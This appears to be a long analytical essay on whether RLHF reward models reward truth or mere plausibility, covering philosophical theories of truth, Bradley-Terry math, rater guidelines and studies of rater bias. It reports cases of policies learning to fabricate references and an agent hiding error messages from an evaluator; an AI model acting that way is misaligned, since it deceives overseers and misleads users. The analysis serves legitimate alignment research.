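# Which Theory of Truth Do Reward Models Implicitly Encode?

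## Reward models and four standards of truth they might apply

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single numerical score. A higher score indicates a higher estimated chance that people will prefer that answer to others. Chatbot developers train reward models on human judgements about which of two answers is better, then use the scores to train the chatbot itself. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

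When a reward model scores a true answer above a false one, the reason may be that the true answer fits the facts. But true answers also tend to fit with whatever else a well-informed person believes, to match what most people would say, and to sound right, and any of these could explain the higher score on its own. Philosophers have defended fit with the facts, fit among beliefs and agreement among people as accounts of what truth is. They haven't defended sounding right as one, but it belongs on the list because a reward model could still be scoring answers by it.

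### From comparisons to scores

RLHF starts from a base model, a language model trained only to continue text. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to Jeb Bush, a deadline under an internet gambling law and some trivia about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that Lambert helped to build, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models name the right president but differ in how they answer, and Lambert describes the preference stage of training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

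The standard training method dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022 and has three steps. Developers first train the base model on example questions with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing its text.

Developers then collect comparisons. A rater, often a paid worker with a long document of instructions, sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Some forms also let the rater mark how much better it is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without ties that Anthropic used in early work. In that work and others, developers discard the degree of preference before training and keep only which answer the rater preferred.

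Developers usually build the reward model by taking the language model from the first step and adding a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, as Lambert explains. Training adjusts the network so that the answers raters chose score higher than the answers they rejected. An assumption called the Bradley-Terry model links the gap between two scores to the probability that a rater chooses one answer over the other. In the last step, the policy, which is the language model being trained, writes answers to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more common.

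Answers in this loop are checked against the world only if a rater happens to do so, and the rater's verdict doesn't show whether that happened. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only preferred to the alternative shown. Both answers may be wrong, and choosing the clearer of two wrong answers produces the same label as choosing a right answer over a wrong one.

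RLHF is no longer the only method used in this late phase of training. Developers now also use rewards from programs that check, say, the answer to a math problem, and many replace some or all of the human comparisons with comparisons by AI systems. But programs can't check the responses to many chatbot requests, so developers still use a learned preference score for those.

### Correspondence, coherence and consensus

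The correspondence theory, the most familiar account of truth, holds that a statement is true if the world is the way the statement describes it. Bertrand Russell gave the modern version in 1912, when he wrote that "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact" and false when there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) gives the example of the belief that Samuel Ramey, an opera singer, sings. This belief is true because Ramey exists and has the property of singing, and the belief combines Ramey and singing in the same way the fact does. If Ramey doesn't dance, the belief that he dances is false because no fact corresponds to it.

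Probably the most damaging objection to the correspondence theory is that people cannot step outside their own minds to compare a thought with reality, so if truth were correspondence, nobody could ever know anything. *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a good reply by distinguishing what truth consists in from how people find it out. Water is H2O, but someone can find out whether a glass contains water by taking a sip or asking a reliable friend, without a chemical analysis.

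The same worry applies more directly to reward models, which typically take in only text and so cannot observe the Moon. Their scores could still track facts about the Moon, just as people without laboratories can recognise water.

Coherence theorists hold that a statement is true if it belongs to a consistent, mutually supporting system of statements, rather than if it matches the world. Brand Blanshard, an American idealist, argued for this view in 1939. Consistency alone is too weak a requirement, because two statements can each be consistent with a system but contradict each other, in which case they cannot both be true. Coherentists therefore require a stronger relation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* lists entailment and mutual explanatory support among the candidates.

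Russell supplied the standard objection here too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherence illustrates it with Jane Austen. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with some set of statements, and "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with another. A coherentist cannot justify choosing the second set by saying that it fits the facts. The usual reply is that the system must consist of things people believe, which excludes the hanging because nobody believes it happened. But coherentists differ on whose beliefs count. Some mean the beliefs of actual people now, others mean the beliefs people would hold at some limit of inquiry, and a few idealists seem to mean those of an omniscient being. Whether a well-told falsehood counts as true depends heavily on which of these they choose.

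Consensus theorists tie truth to agreement among people. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher and social theorist, held in the early 1970s that the condition for a statement's truth is "the potential assent of all others", a formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces through his later work. By "potential" he meant the agreement people would reach by reasoning together under ideal conditions. He later named the most important presuppositions of such a discussion, none of which a show of hands meets by itself: nobody with something relevant to contribute is excluded, everyone has an equal voice, people are free to speak honestly, and there is no coercion.

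Good reasons can still lead everyone to a falsehood, so even very strong justification doesn't seem to guarantee truth. Habermas saw this difficulty himself. He never allowed his main essay on the consensus theory to appear in English, and he came to think that the objective world, not ideal agreement, makes a statement true. A cruder version of the theory counts a claim as true if most people now accept it. Hardly any philosopher defends this version, but it has to be included because a network trained on many people's votes could quite easily end up following it.

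Pragmatists begin from the practical difference that calling a belief true makes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) associates Charles Sanders Peirce with the idea that truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and William James with the idea that true beliefs are the ones that prove useful. Peirce's version amounts to the most demanding form of consensus, while James's faces the problem that some falsehoods are useful.

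Philosophers disagree about which theory of truth is correct. In a 2009 survey of faculty in 99 leading departments, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on correspondence, 50.8% accepted or leaned toward correspondence and only 6.9% toward "epistemic" theories, which include coherence and ideal consensus. Another 24.8% favoured deflationism, the view that "snow is white" is true just if snow is white and that there is nothing deeper to add. Deflationism doesn't need a separate standard here, because a deflationist and a correspondence theorist would mark the same answers true on a plain question of fact.

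### Plausibility

A claim is plausible if it seems true to a particular audience. Plausibility is a poor account of truth because it can vary while the facts stay the same. A claim can seem obvious to a schoolchild and absurd to an astronomer, and adding a chart can make a doubtful claim convincing.

Richard Rorty, an American pragmatist philosopher, came closest to embracing this standard. In 1979 he described truth as merely "what our peers will, *ceteris paribus*, let us get away with saying". He admitted that the phrase was provocative. One defence of him is that he was describing how people use the word "true", not offering a theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pragmatism records his critics' objection that he had made truth relative to whatever an audience will accept. The remark is hard to defend as a definition of truth, but it is an uncomfortably good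 description of how a rater works.

Raters read two answers and record which one seems better to them, so a false answer that seems true can win the comparison. A reward model could therefore predict their choices well by learning whatever makes answers *seem* true. Plausibility isn't a theory of truth, but it belongs on a list with three such theories because training could teach the model to reward it instead.

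Plausibility and consensus are easy to confuse because both depend on what people think. Consensus is agreement with a claim, such as that Paris is the capital of France, however it is phrased. Plausibility is how convincing an answer seems as written, so it can change with the wording. Adding an invented footnote to a false answer doesn't change how many people already held the false belief, but it may make the answer more convincing to a reader who sees the footnote.

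### Definitions, criteria and the operative standard

Correspondence, coherence and consensus can each serve as a definition, which states what truth is, or as a criterion, which is a test for deciding what to accept. Richard Kirkham, whose scheme appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls defining truth the metaphysical project and finding a criterion the justification project. A criterion in his sense is "some characteristic, possessed by most true statements", that people can use to judge whether a given statement is probably true. Since only most true statements need to have the characteristic, a criterion can sometimes fail and still be useful.

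Modern defenders of coherence typically treat it as what justifies a belief, while either accepting correspondence as the account of truth or taking the notion of truth for granted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Blanshard rejected this combination. He argued that if truth were correspondence, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match reality, so coherence would be no test of truth. Since he held that coherence is the test, he concluded that truth must itself be coherence. Nicholas Rescher replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherence, that this argument works only if the test is infallible. Rescher seems right, and a reward model's score can likewise be a useful but fallible sign of truth, which makes it worth asking where the score fails.

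Early critics of pragmatism argued that nobody can have a test for truth without first knowing what truth is. Susan Haack has replied on the pragmatists' behalf that their view of meaning would have led them to reject the distinction between a definition of truth and a criterion for it. Experimenters who study reward models do not have to resolve this dispute, but they must grade answers as true or false by some means other than the score under test, so that they have something independent to compare it with.

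The question about reward models concerns criteria. A reward model sorts answers into better and worse, as a criterion does, and it can do this without a definition of truth. Its operative standard is the property that actually raises the score it gives an answer when the answer's other features are held fixed.

A device's operative standard can differ from its purpose. People install smoke alarms to detect fires, but the alarms respond to particles in the air, including those from burnt toast. We can identify that standard without assuming that the alarm has a concept of fire.

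A reward model follows correspondence, in the sense used here, if its score goes up when a claim changes from false to true while length, tone, popularity and references stay the same. This definition leaves open how the network produces the score and what information about truth it holds internally. A debate judge can know that a speaker is wrong on the facts and still award the round on delivery, so studying delivery would help predict the judge's decisions. A reward model may also apply more than one standard. Its score might rise a little with truth and a lot with polish, or follow the facts in arithmetic and popular opinion in history.

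### The Great Wall from the Moon

An observer standing on the Moon cannot see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. The human eye can separate two points if they are about one sixtieth of a degree apart. At the Moon's distance of roughly 384,000 kilometres, that angle spans about 110 kilometres. Even at a generous width of ten metres, the Wall is about ten thousand times too narrow. The eye is better at detecting long, high-contrast lines than separating points, but even such a line would have to be about a kilometre wide to be visible.

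Now consider four answers to the question.

- Plain: "No. The Wall is only a few metres wide, far too narrow for the eye to pick out from the Moon."
- Popular: "Yes. You can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon."
- Elaborate: "Yes. A dot as narrow as the Wall would vanish at that distance, but the eye picks out long lines far more easily than dots, and the Wall runs for thousands of kilometres. When the sun is low, the Wall's shadow broadens the line. The Moon has no air to blur the view. So the Wall shows up as a fine thread across northern China."
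- Cited: "Yes, this is firmly established. Harmon and Liu documented the sighting in the Journal of Orbital Observation in 1974, and a major review confirmed it in 1998."

Only the plain answer is true. The sighting, Harmon and Liu, their journal and the review are all invented for the example. The elaborate answer is the most instructive of the false ones because most of what it contains is correct. The eye does favour lines over dots, a low sun does lengthen shadows, and the Moon has almost no air (though the Earth's own air still lies in the way). The sentences are consistent and support each other, but they leave out a number that shows the conclusion is false.

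Assume, for the example, that most members of the public would say yes if someone asked them cold. The four standards then come apart.

| Standard | Highest-scoring answer | Reason | What would shift the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Plain | The Wall is too narrow to see from the Moon | Only different facts |
| Coherence | Elaborate | Its sentences explain and support one another | A wider system of beliefs, with the figures for distance and eyesight in it, favours the plain answer |
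| Consensus | Popular | Most people would say it, and it adds nothing they might dispute | A poll of astronomers, or Peirce's end of inquiry, favours the plain answer |
| Plausibility | Cited | Confidence and references impress a reader who does not check them | A reader who knows the subject, or looks for the journal, favours the plain answer |

The popular answer comes out ahead in the consensus row because it makes only the central claim. The elaborate and cited answers make the same claim, so a poll on it would not separate the three. But they also add details on which there is no consensus, since few people have a settled opinion about shadows on the Wall and nobody has one about Harmon and Liu.

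The last column matters because coherence moves toward the plain answer when the system of beliefs improves, consensus when the community does, and plausibility when the reader does. In their idealised forms, which are the ones philosophers take seriously, these standards would rarely disagree with correspondence about a question like this. An experiment on scores can therefore distinguish correspondence from the crude forms, which are an answer's fit with itself, the opinion of the crowd and the impression on a hurried reader. It is much less able to show whether a reward model tracks the facts or what the best-informed people would agree on.

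A high score for the plain answer would therefore prove little by itself. It would prove even less for this question, because corrections of the Great Wall story are nearly as easy to find as the story. A network trained on many of those corrections might score the plain answer highest because it follows the consensus among the people who wrote them.

The answers also differ in ways unrelated to truth. The elaborate one is several times as long as the plain one, and Lambert lists a preference for verbosity among the known biases in preference data. If the elaborate answer scored highest, coherence and length would be equally good explanations. Changing one property at a time would separate them. Writing out the arithmetic in full would give an elaborate true answer to compare with the elaborate false one. If only the invented references were added to the popular answer, any rise in its score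 must come from them. Four answers are enough to state the predictions, but testing them requires many more, in matched pairs.

### Why ordinary questions settle nothing

When a reward model scores "Paris" above "Lyon" as the capital of France, it does what all four standards predict. "Paris" is true (correspondence), fits with everything in the atlas (coherence), is accepted by nearly everyone (consensus), and sounds right (plausibility). More questions of this sort would not show which standard the model applies, because the standards agree on all of them.

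An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, each with one true and one false answer, and the true answer is the more plausible one in 950 of them. In the other 50, the false answer is more plausible. A reward model that followed only plausibility would pick the true answer 95% of the time, and its developers could reasonably believe they had built something close to a truth detector. But it would get all 50 of the other pairs wrong. A model that followed the facts would get them all right, yet its overall accuracy would be only five percentage points higher.

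Because of the same overlap, we can't tell from the raters' instructions which standard a reward model applies. Even if developers ask for truthful answers and raters sincerely try to choose them, a model that picks up on either truth or plausibility will predict their choices about equally well, as long as the two go together in the comparisons.

Awkward pairs may be rare in a test set but become more common during policy training, because reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers regardless of why they score well. Lambert calls reward models proxy objectives for this reason, and training against a proxy is prone to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. If an invented reference raises the score and brings no penalty, training will push the policy toward inventing references, even on questions where the comparisons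 never contained one.

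## What training on pairwise comparisons makes a reward model learn

Developers turn raters' choices into scores with a formula that contains the scores of two answers and a record of which one the rater chose. It has no term for truth, so the facts can affect the scores only by affecting the choices. We can calculate the size of that effect for idealised raters and unlimited data.

### The score difference equals the raters' log-odds

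Write $r(A)$ for the score that a reward model gives to answer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities. The formula dates from 1952. In *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" and says it stuck because it worked in early RLHF.

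Training adjusts the network to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For a single comparison the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

This comes to 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by a point and 1.31 when it trails by a point.

Now suppose that an unlimited number of raters compare A with B, and that a share $p$ of them choose A. If A leads by $d$ points, the average loss is $-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$. The slope of this curve is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss stops falling where $\sigma(d) = p$, which means

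$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds that raters prefer A. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the general version in *When Your AIs Deceive You* and credit it to earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. If raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, their choice probabilities determine every score up to a constant added to all of them, because σ can be inverted.

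The raters' reasons for choosing do not affect this result. If 44% of them prefer the true answer, the reward model learns the same score difference whether some looked the answer up or all of them guessed.

### How many raters have to check

Take the Great Wall question again, and suppose that raters see the plain true answer beside the false one with invented references. A share $q$ of them check the facts and choose the true answer. The others go by impression and choose the false answer with probability $s$. The true answer gets every checker's vote and a fraction $1-s$ of the rest:

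$$P(\text{true preferred}) = q + (1-q)(1-s) = 1 - s + qs$$

It scores higher than the false answer only if this exceeds one half, which requires

$$q > \frac{s - 0.5}{s}$$

If the references lead a share $s = 0.8$ of the raters who don't check to prefer the false answer, more than 37.5% of all raters have to check for the true answer to win a majority. With 30% checking, the true answer gets 44% of the votes and scores about 0.24 lower than the false one. The threshold rises with $s$, from about 17% at $s = 0.6$ to 50% when everyone who doesn't check prefers the false answer, so with only two answers it is always enough for a majority of raters to check.

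Despite the deficit of 0.24, this reward model's scores depend partly on correspondence. Suppose the same raters compare two equally convincing answers, one true and one false. The 30% who check choose the true one and the others split evenly, so the true answer gets 65% of the votes and leads by 0.62. Changing a claim from false to true therefore raises its score if its persuasiveness stays fixed. The score also depends on plausibility, which outweighs truth in the Great Wall pair. An experimenter using pairs of equally convincing answers could correctly find that a reward model rewards truth, and a policy trained against it could still learn to make up references.

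Researchers also can't work out $q$ from the votes alone. The true answer would get 44% of the votes if 30% of raters checked and $s = 0.8$, but also if nobody checked and $s = 0.56$. Researchers have to measure separately how often real raters check.

### How the policy amplifies a small difference

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. To estimate it, developers sample answers from the policy, divide each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the policy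 favours answers that the reference would rarely give.

Training then maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that does this best:

$$\pi^*(A) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\; e^{r(A)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$ and $\pi^*(A)$ are the probabilities of answer A to a given prompt under the reference policy and the best policy, and $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer starts with its probability under the reference policy, and the formula multiplies this by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. If we compare two answers, $Z$ cancels. Substituting the log-odds for the score difference leaves a simple rule:

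$$\text{policy odds} = \text{reference odds} \times (\text{rater odds})^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose that $1/\beta = 5$ and that the reference policy gives the true and the false answer equally often. If 30% of raters check, the rater odds for the true answer are 0.44/0.56, or about 0.79. The trained policy's odds are the fifth power of that, about 0.30, so the true answer's share falls from 50% to about 23%. The trained policy gives the false answer more than three times as often as the true one, although raters favored it only 56 to 44.

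Above the threshold, the same exponent favours the true answer. If half of the raters check instead of 30%, the true answer gets 60% of the votes and the policy gives it 88% of the time. The result also depends on the policy's starting point. Even with 30% checking, a policy that began by giving the true answer 90% of the time would still give it 73% of the time.

A smaller β makes all of this more extreme. Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives 0.05 as the current setting in open-instruct, a public training codebase. At that value, the true answer's share would drop from 50% to below 1%, though this drop is only illustrative because real training runs often rescale their rewards. Lambert also reports that several 2026 recipes for training agents drop the penalty. But the argument for dropping it mainly concerns rewards from programs that check the work, which are much less prone to over-optimisation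 than reward models.

Rafailov and colleagues remark that a language model should learn about a misconception that half of people hold, but shouldn't assert it half of the time. Preference training can't bring this about if half of the raters hold the misconception and vote accordingly. The misconception and the correct answer then get equal scores, and the policy asserts the misconception as often as the reference policy did. The same is true of their method, DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model but has the same optimum.

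### When raters know different things

When raters who know different things compare three or more answers, there may be no set of scores that fits all their votes, so training produces a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that compromise is. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what they know.

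A reward model's fitted scores provably rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a network flexible enough to represent any set of scores. The loss reaches its minimum only when each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its actual one. Since an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

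For example, suppose raters compare three answers to the Great Wall question: a plain no (the true answer), a yes, and a hedge ("It depends on the light and on your eyesight"). The 55% of raters who know the facts rank the answers, from best to worst, no, hedge, yes. The other 45% half remember the story and rank them hedge, yes, no.

| Answer | Beats the no | Beats the hedge | Beats the yes | Average |
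|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (true) | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Hedge | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Yes | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers the true answer to each of the others, but the hedge still gets the highest score. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes puts the hedge about half a point above the true answer, as if 63% of raters preferred it, when only 45% do. If developers remove the yes from the comparisons, the true answer leads again by 55 to 45. So whether the true answer outscores the hedge depends on whether raters also saw a bad third answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this tendency in general terms, noting that Borda count favours consensus candidates, smooths over sharp disagreement, and can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head to head.

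Comparisons also don't record how strongly a rater feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs. The researchers prove that even unlimited comparisons aren't always enough to work out how much raters value an answer on average. For the same reason, on a factual question, a rater who has done the calculation counts as much as one with a vague hunch.

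A Borda count of raters' preferences is hard to describe as consensus in any sense that a philosopher has defended. Habermas required the agreement that people would reach by reasoning together, but in the standard procedure raters vote without hearing each other's reasons. Peirce required inquiry to run its course, but here it stops when each rater votes. Even the crude version of the theory, on which the majority view is true, doesn't quite fit, because the majority's favourite can lose a Borda count. The result is better described as an average of opinions, and how well-examined that average is depends on how many raters examined the question before voting.

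There is a case for averaging labels when they are votes on how an assistant should behave. On a factual question such as the width of the Great Wall, a rater is more like a witness, and a sensible investigator asks which witnesses had a good view instead of averaging their accounts. Developers seldom say whether they take raters to be voters or witnesses. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions involved, including what qualifications raters need and whether to preserve their disagreements or average them out, and describes the published justifications as "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated". *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) objects that developers treat reconciling conflicting labels as a technical detail, although it amounts to choosing a voting rule.

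One possible remedy is to estimate how reliable each rater is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes models with a separate parameter for how closely each rater's choices follow the common ranking. These models give more weight to consistent raters, but consistent raters aren't always knowledgeable. Suppose each rater judges many pairs like the one with the invented references, and 30% of raters always check. If the others choose the false answer 80% of the time, the best fit ranks the true answers higher because the checkers are perfectly consistent. If the others choose it 90% of the time, they are consistent and numerous enough that the best fit ranks the false answers higher and treats the checkers' choices as noise.

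Filtering raters by consistency can change the outcome. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) took majority verdicts from groups of five raters on whether prompts were harmful. Drawing only on the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only on the less consistent half flipped 11. These were judgements of harm, so they don't show which half would judge facts better.

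### Correcting for what raters believe

Raters who choose the answer with invented references may well want a true answer and think they have found one. If developers knew what the raters believed about each answer, they could perhaps infer this preference for truth from the mistaken choice.

Lang and colleagues first analyse standard RLHF without such a correction. In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide its error messages, while the evaluator sees only the log. The evaluator prefers whichever run seems better from the log, but standard RLHF treats that preference as a judgment of what actually happened. They prove that, with unlimited data, it favours the policy whose work looks best to the evaluator, whether or not it is best. In the software example, that policy hides its errors if the evaluator is not suspicious enough of a clean log. This result is about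 as close as the theory comes to a proof that RLHF rewards plausibility, though the work that looks best is also the best when the evaluator's beliefs are accurate.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) examines how to correct for evaluators' mistaken beliefs. Lang and Forré discuss an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and approved because it seemed to be grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Someone who knew about the mistake could attribute the approval to grasping and train the robot to do that. In the formal version, an evaluator's feedback is the sum, over all features, of the degree to which the evaluator *believes* each feature is present multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. If developers know the beliefs, they can try to solve for the values.

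Whether they succeed depends on how much the raters' beliefs vary. Suppose raters care about whether an answer is true and whether it has sources, and they believe an answer is true exactly when they believe it is well sourced. If answers with both features score three points more than answers with neither, truth might be worth three points and sources nothing, or the other way round, and more data of this kind would not settle which. If raters also score an answer they recognise as true but unsourced, and it gets two points more than an answer with neither feature, then truth is worth two points and sources one. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity disappears when the raters' beliefs, taken together, span every combination of features that can occur. A flaw that no rater notices fails this condition because it never affects the feedback.

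Developers also need a good enough account of raters' beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, where no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Lang and Forré relax the requirement further. Their model doesn't have to use the raters' own concepts, as long as a linear translation into those concepts exists and agrees with what the raters believe. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large pretrained network, but haven't tested this. Both papers assume that raters choose rationally given their beliefs, apart from random noise, which Lang and colleagues admit is false in practice.

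The experiments so far are very small. Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of their software-installation examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected method found it in three. In the case where the corrected method failed, the feedback fitted more than one set of values. This was also true of one of the successes, which they attributed to luck.

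Even a perfect correction would recover only what raters value. Developers who learned that raters value truth more than references would still need a way to tell whether a new answer is true. If the raters can't provide one, it has to come from the network or an outside check.

### Sparse labels

Real datasets fall far short of the unlimited data that these results assume. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by the same Bradley-Terry method. The leaderboard had 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate a separate score for every answer, let alone to detect a 56 to 44 split among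 raters who saw the same pair.

The network gets around this by pooling answers that resemble one another in its internal features. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the underlying preferences vary smoothly enough with those features, the estimated preference probabilities approach the true ones as data accumulates. "True" here means true to the raters, so more labels from the same raters would only measure the 0.24 deficit of the plain answer about the Great Wall more precisely. The scores are least certain where raters are nearly unanimous, because a small error in a probability close to 100% produces a large error in the log-odds.

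Because of pooling, the result also depends on the network's features. If its features separate answers with references from answers without them, but not true claims from false ones, the checkers' votes look like noise and the advantage of 0.62 for truth disappears. If its features do separate true from false, the votes on the Great Wall can raise the scores of true answers on subjects that no rater saw. The proofs about unlimited data don't determine which of these happens, or how the model scores an answer unlike any in the dataset. Policy training tends to produce such answers, and Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate.

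## What human raters reward when they compare answers

Whether most raters choose a true answer over a false one depends on how many check the facts and how strongly the rest prefer a convincing falsehood. There is little direct evidence on how many check. But some developers have published the instructions they give raters, and researchers have measured how raters respond to a confident tone and to citations.

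### What the guidelines ask for

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), includes part of the instructions given to raters. An answer is truthful if it "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". A summary shouldn't add details that the original text lacks, and an answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should reject the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. These instructions express the correspondence theory of truth in everyday language. But nothing in the published part requires raters to look anything up, and a rater could judge both examples using general knowledge or the supplied text.

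OpenAI also told the raters who labelled the training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness, and reversed the order only for the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from raters who had been told to put helpfulness first. Even under the evaluation rule, raters could choose a much more helpful answer over a slightly more truthful one if little was at stake. In borderline cases, they were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, but people can be happy with an answer that misinforms them.

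NVIDIA's guidelines are stricter. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 raters in the United States scored answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including correctness and coherence. A correct answer must be "based on facts, no hallucinations, no mistakes" and cover everything the prompt asked for. Raters who can't verify key information can mark themselves as unsure. In the guidelines for a companion set of comparisons, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), correctness ranks second, after following the prompt's instructions and ahead of formatting and clarity, and raters should search the internet when they are unsure whether an answer is correct. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), people had to pass a training course and trial assignments before joining the HelpSteer project.

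Raters in the companion project could also reject both answers. One example in the guidelines asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two answers are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time.

The rule's weakness is that it depends on raters recognizing when they need to search. A rater who is certain that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon has no reason to look it up. The rule should work well for obscure facts, where raters know that they don't know, and badly for popular misconceptions, which are the cases where consensus and correspondence theories of truth give different results.

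Searching also takes time, and these guidelines don't mention a time allowance. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the available datasets usually don't record time on task, breaks or workload. They hypothesize, though they have no data yet, that sustained strain changes what raters prefer, and that the change won't average out if it pushes most raters in the same direction. The same could be true of haste.

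### How closely correctness tracks helpfulness

Unusually, HelpSteer2 has separate ratings for correctness and coherence, which allows a rough comparison of two of the four standards. Wang and colleagues found that helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, and only 0.08 with the length of the answer. Their explanation for the gap between correctness and coherence is that nearly all the answers were coherent (the average rating was 3.64 out of 4), so raters had to distinguish between them by factual accuracy.

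At face value, this is the best evidence that raters reward correspondence. I would discount it considerably, if only because the same people gave both ratings, and a rater may mark an answer as correct because they like it.

The correctness rating also covers completeness, so part of the correlation may reflect how much of the request an answer dealt with.

Wang and colleagues also filtered the published ratings for agreement. They collected up to five ratings per answer, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped raters who consistently disagreed with the others. In total, they and their contractor excluded about half of all annotations. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

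Filtering out dissenters makes sense if they are careless. But if three of five raters share a misconception and the other two looked the answer up, the filter keeps the three who are wrong. The data then favor consensus because the developers treated agreement as a sign of a good label, whatever standard the individual raters had in mind. At least two human reviewers checked each annotation, which may have kept some well-informed dissenters' labels in the data.

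### A confident tone hides errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark whether each of 900 answers contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake, a contradiction or an unjustified refusal. A different group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models.

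Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The weight on factual errors may be low because raters noticed the errors and didn't care, or because they didn't notice them. The error marks came from crowdworkers who missed many mistakes, and unreliable marks tend to shrink a regression weight.

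An attention check in the same experiment is a reason to distrust the 0.94 correlation. Some of the answers shown to crowdworkers had been written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory. Neither quality depends on the prompt, and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their detailed judgements.

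The second experiment varied the tone. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. They excluded refusals from the comparison because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

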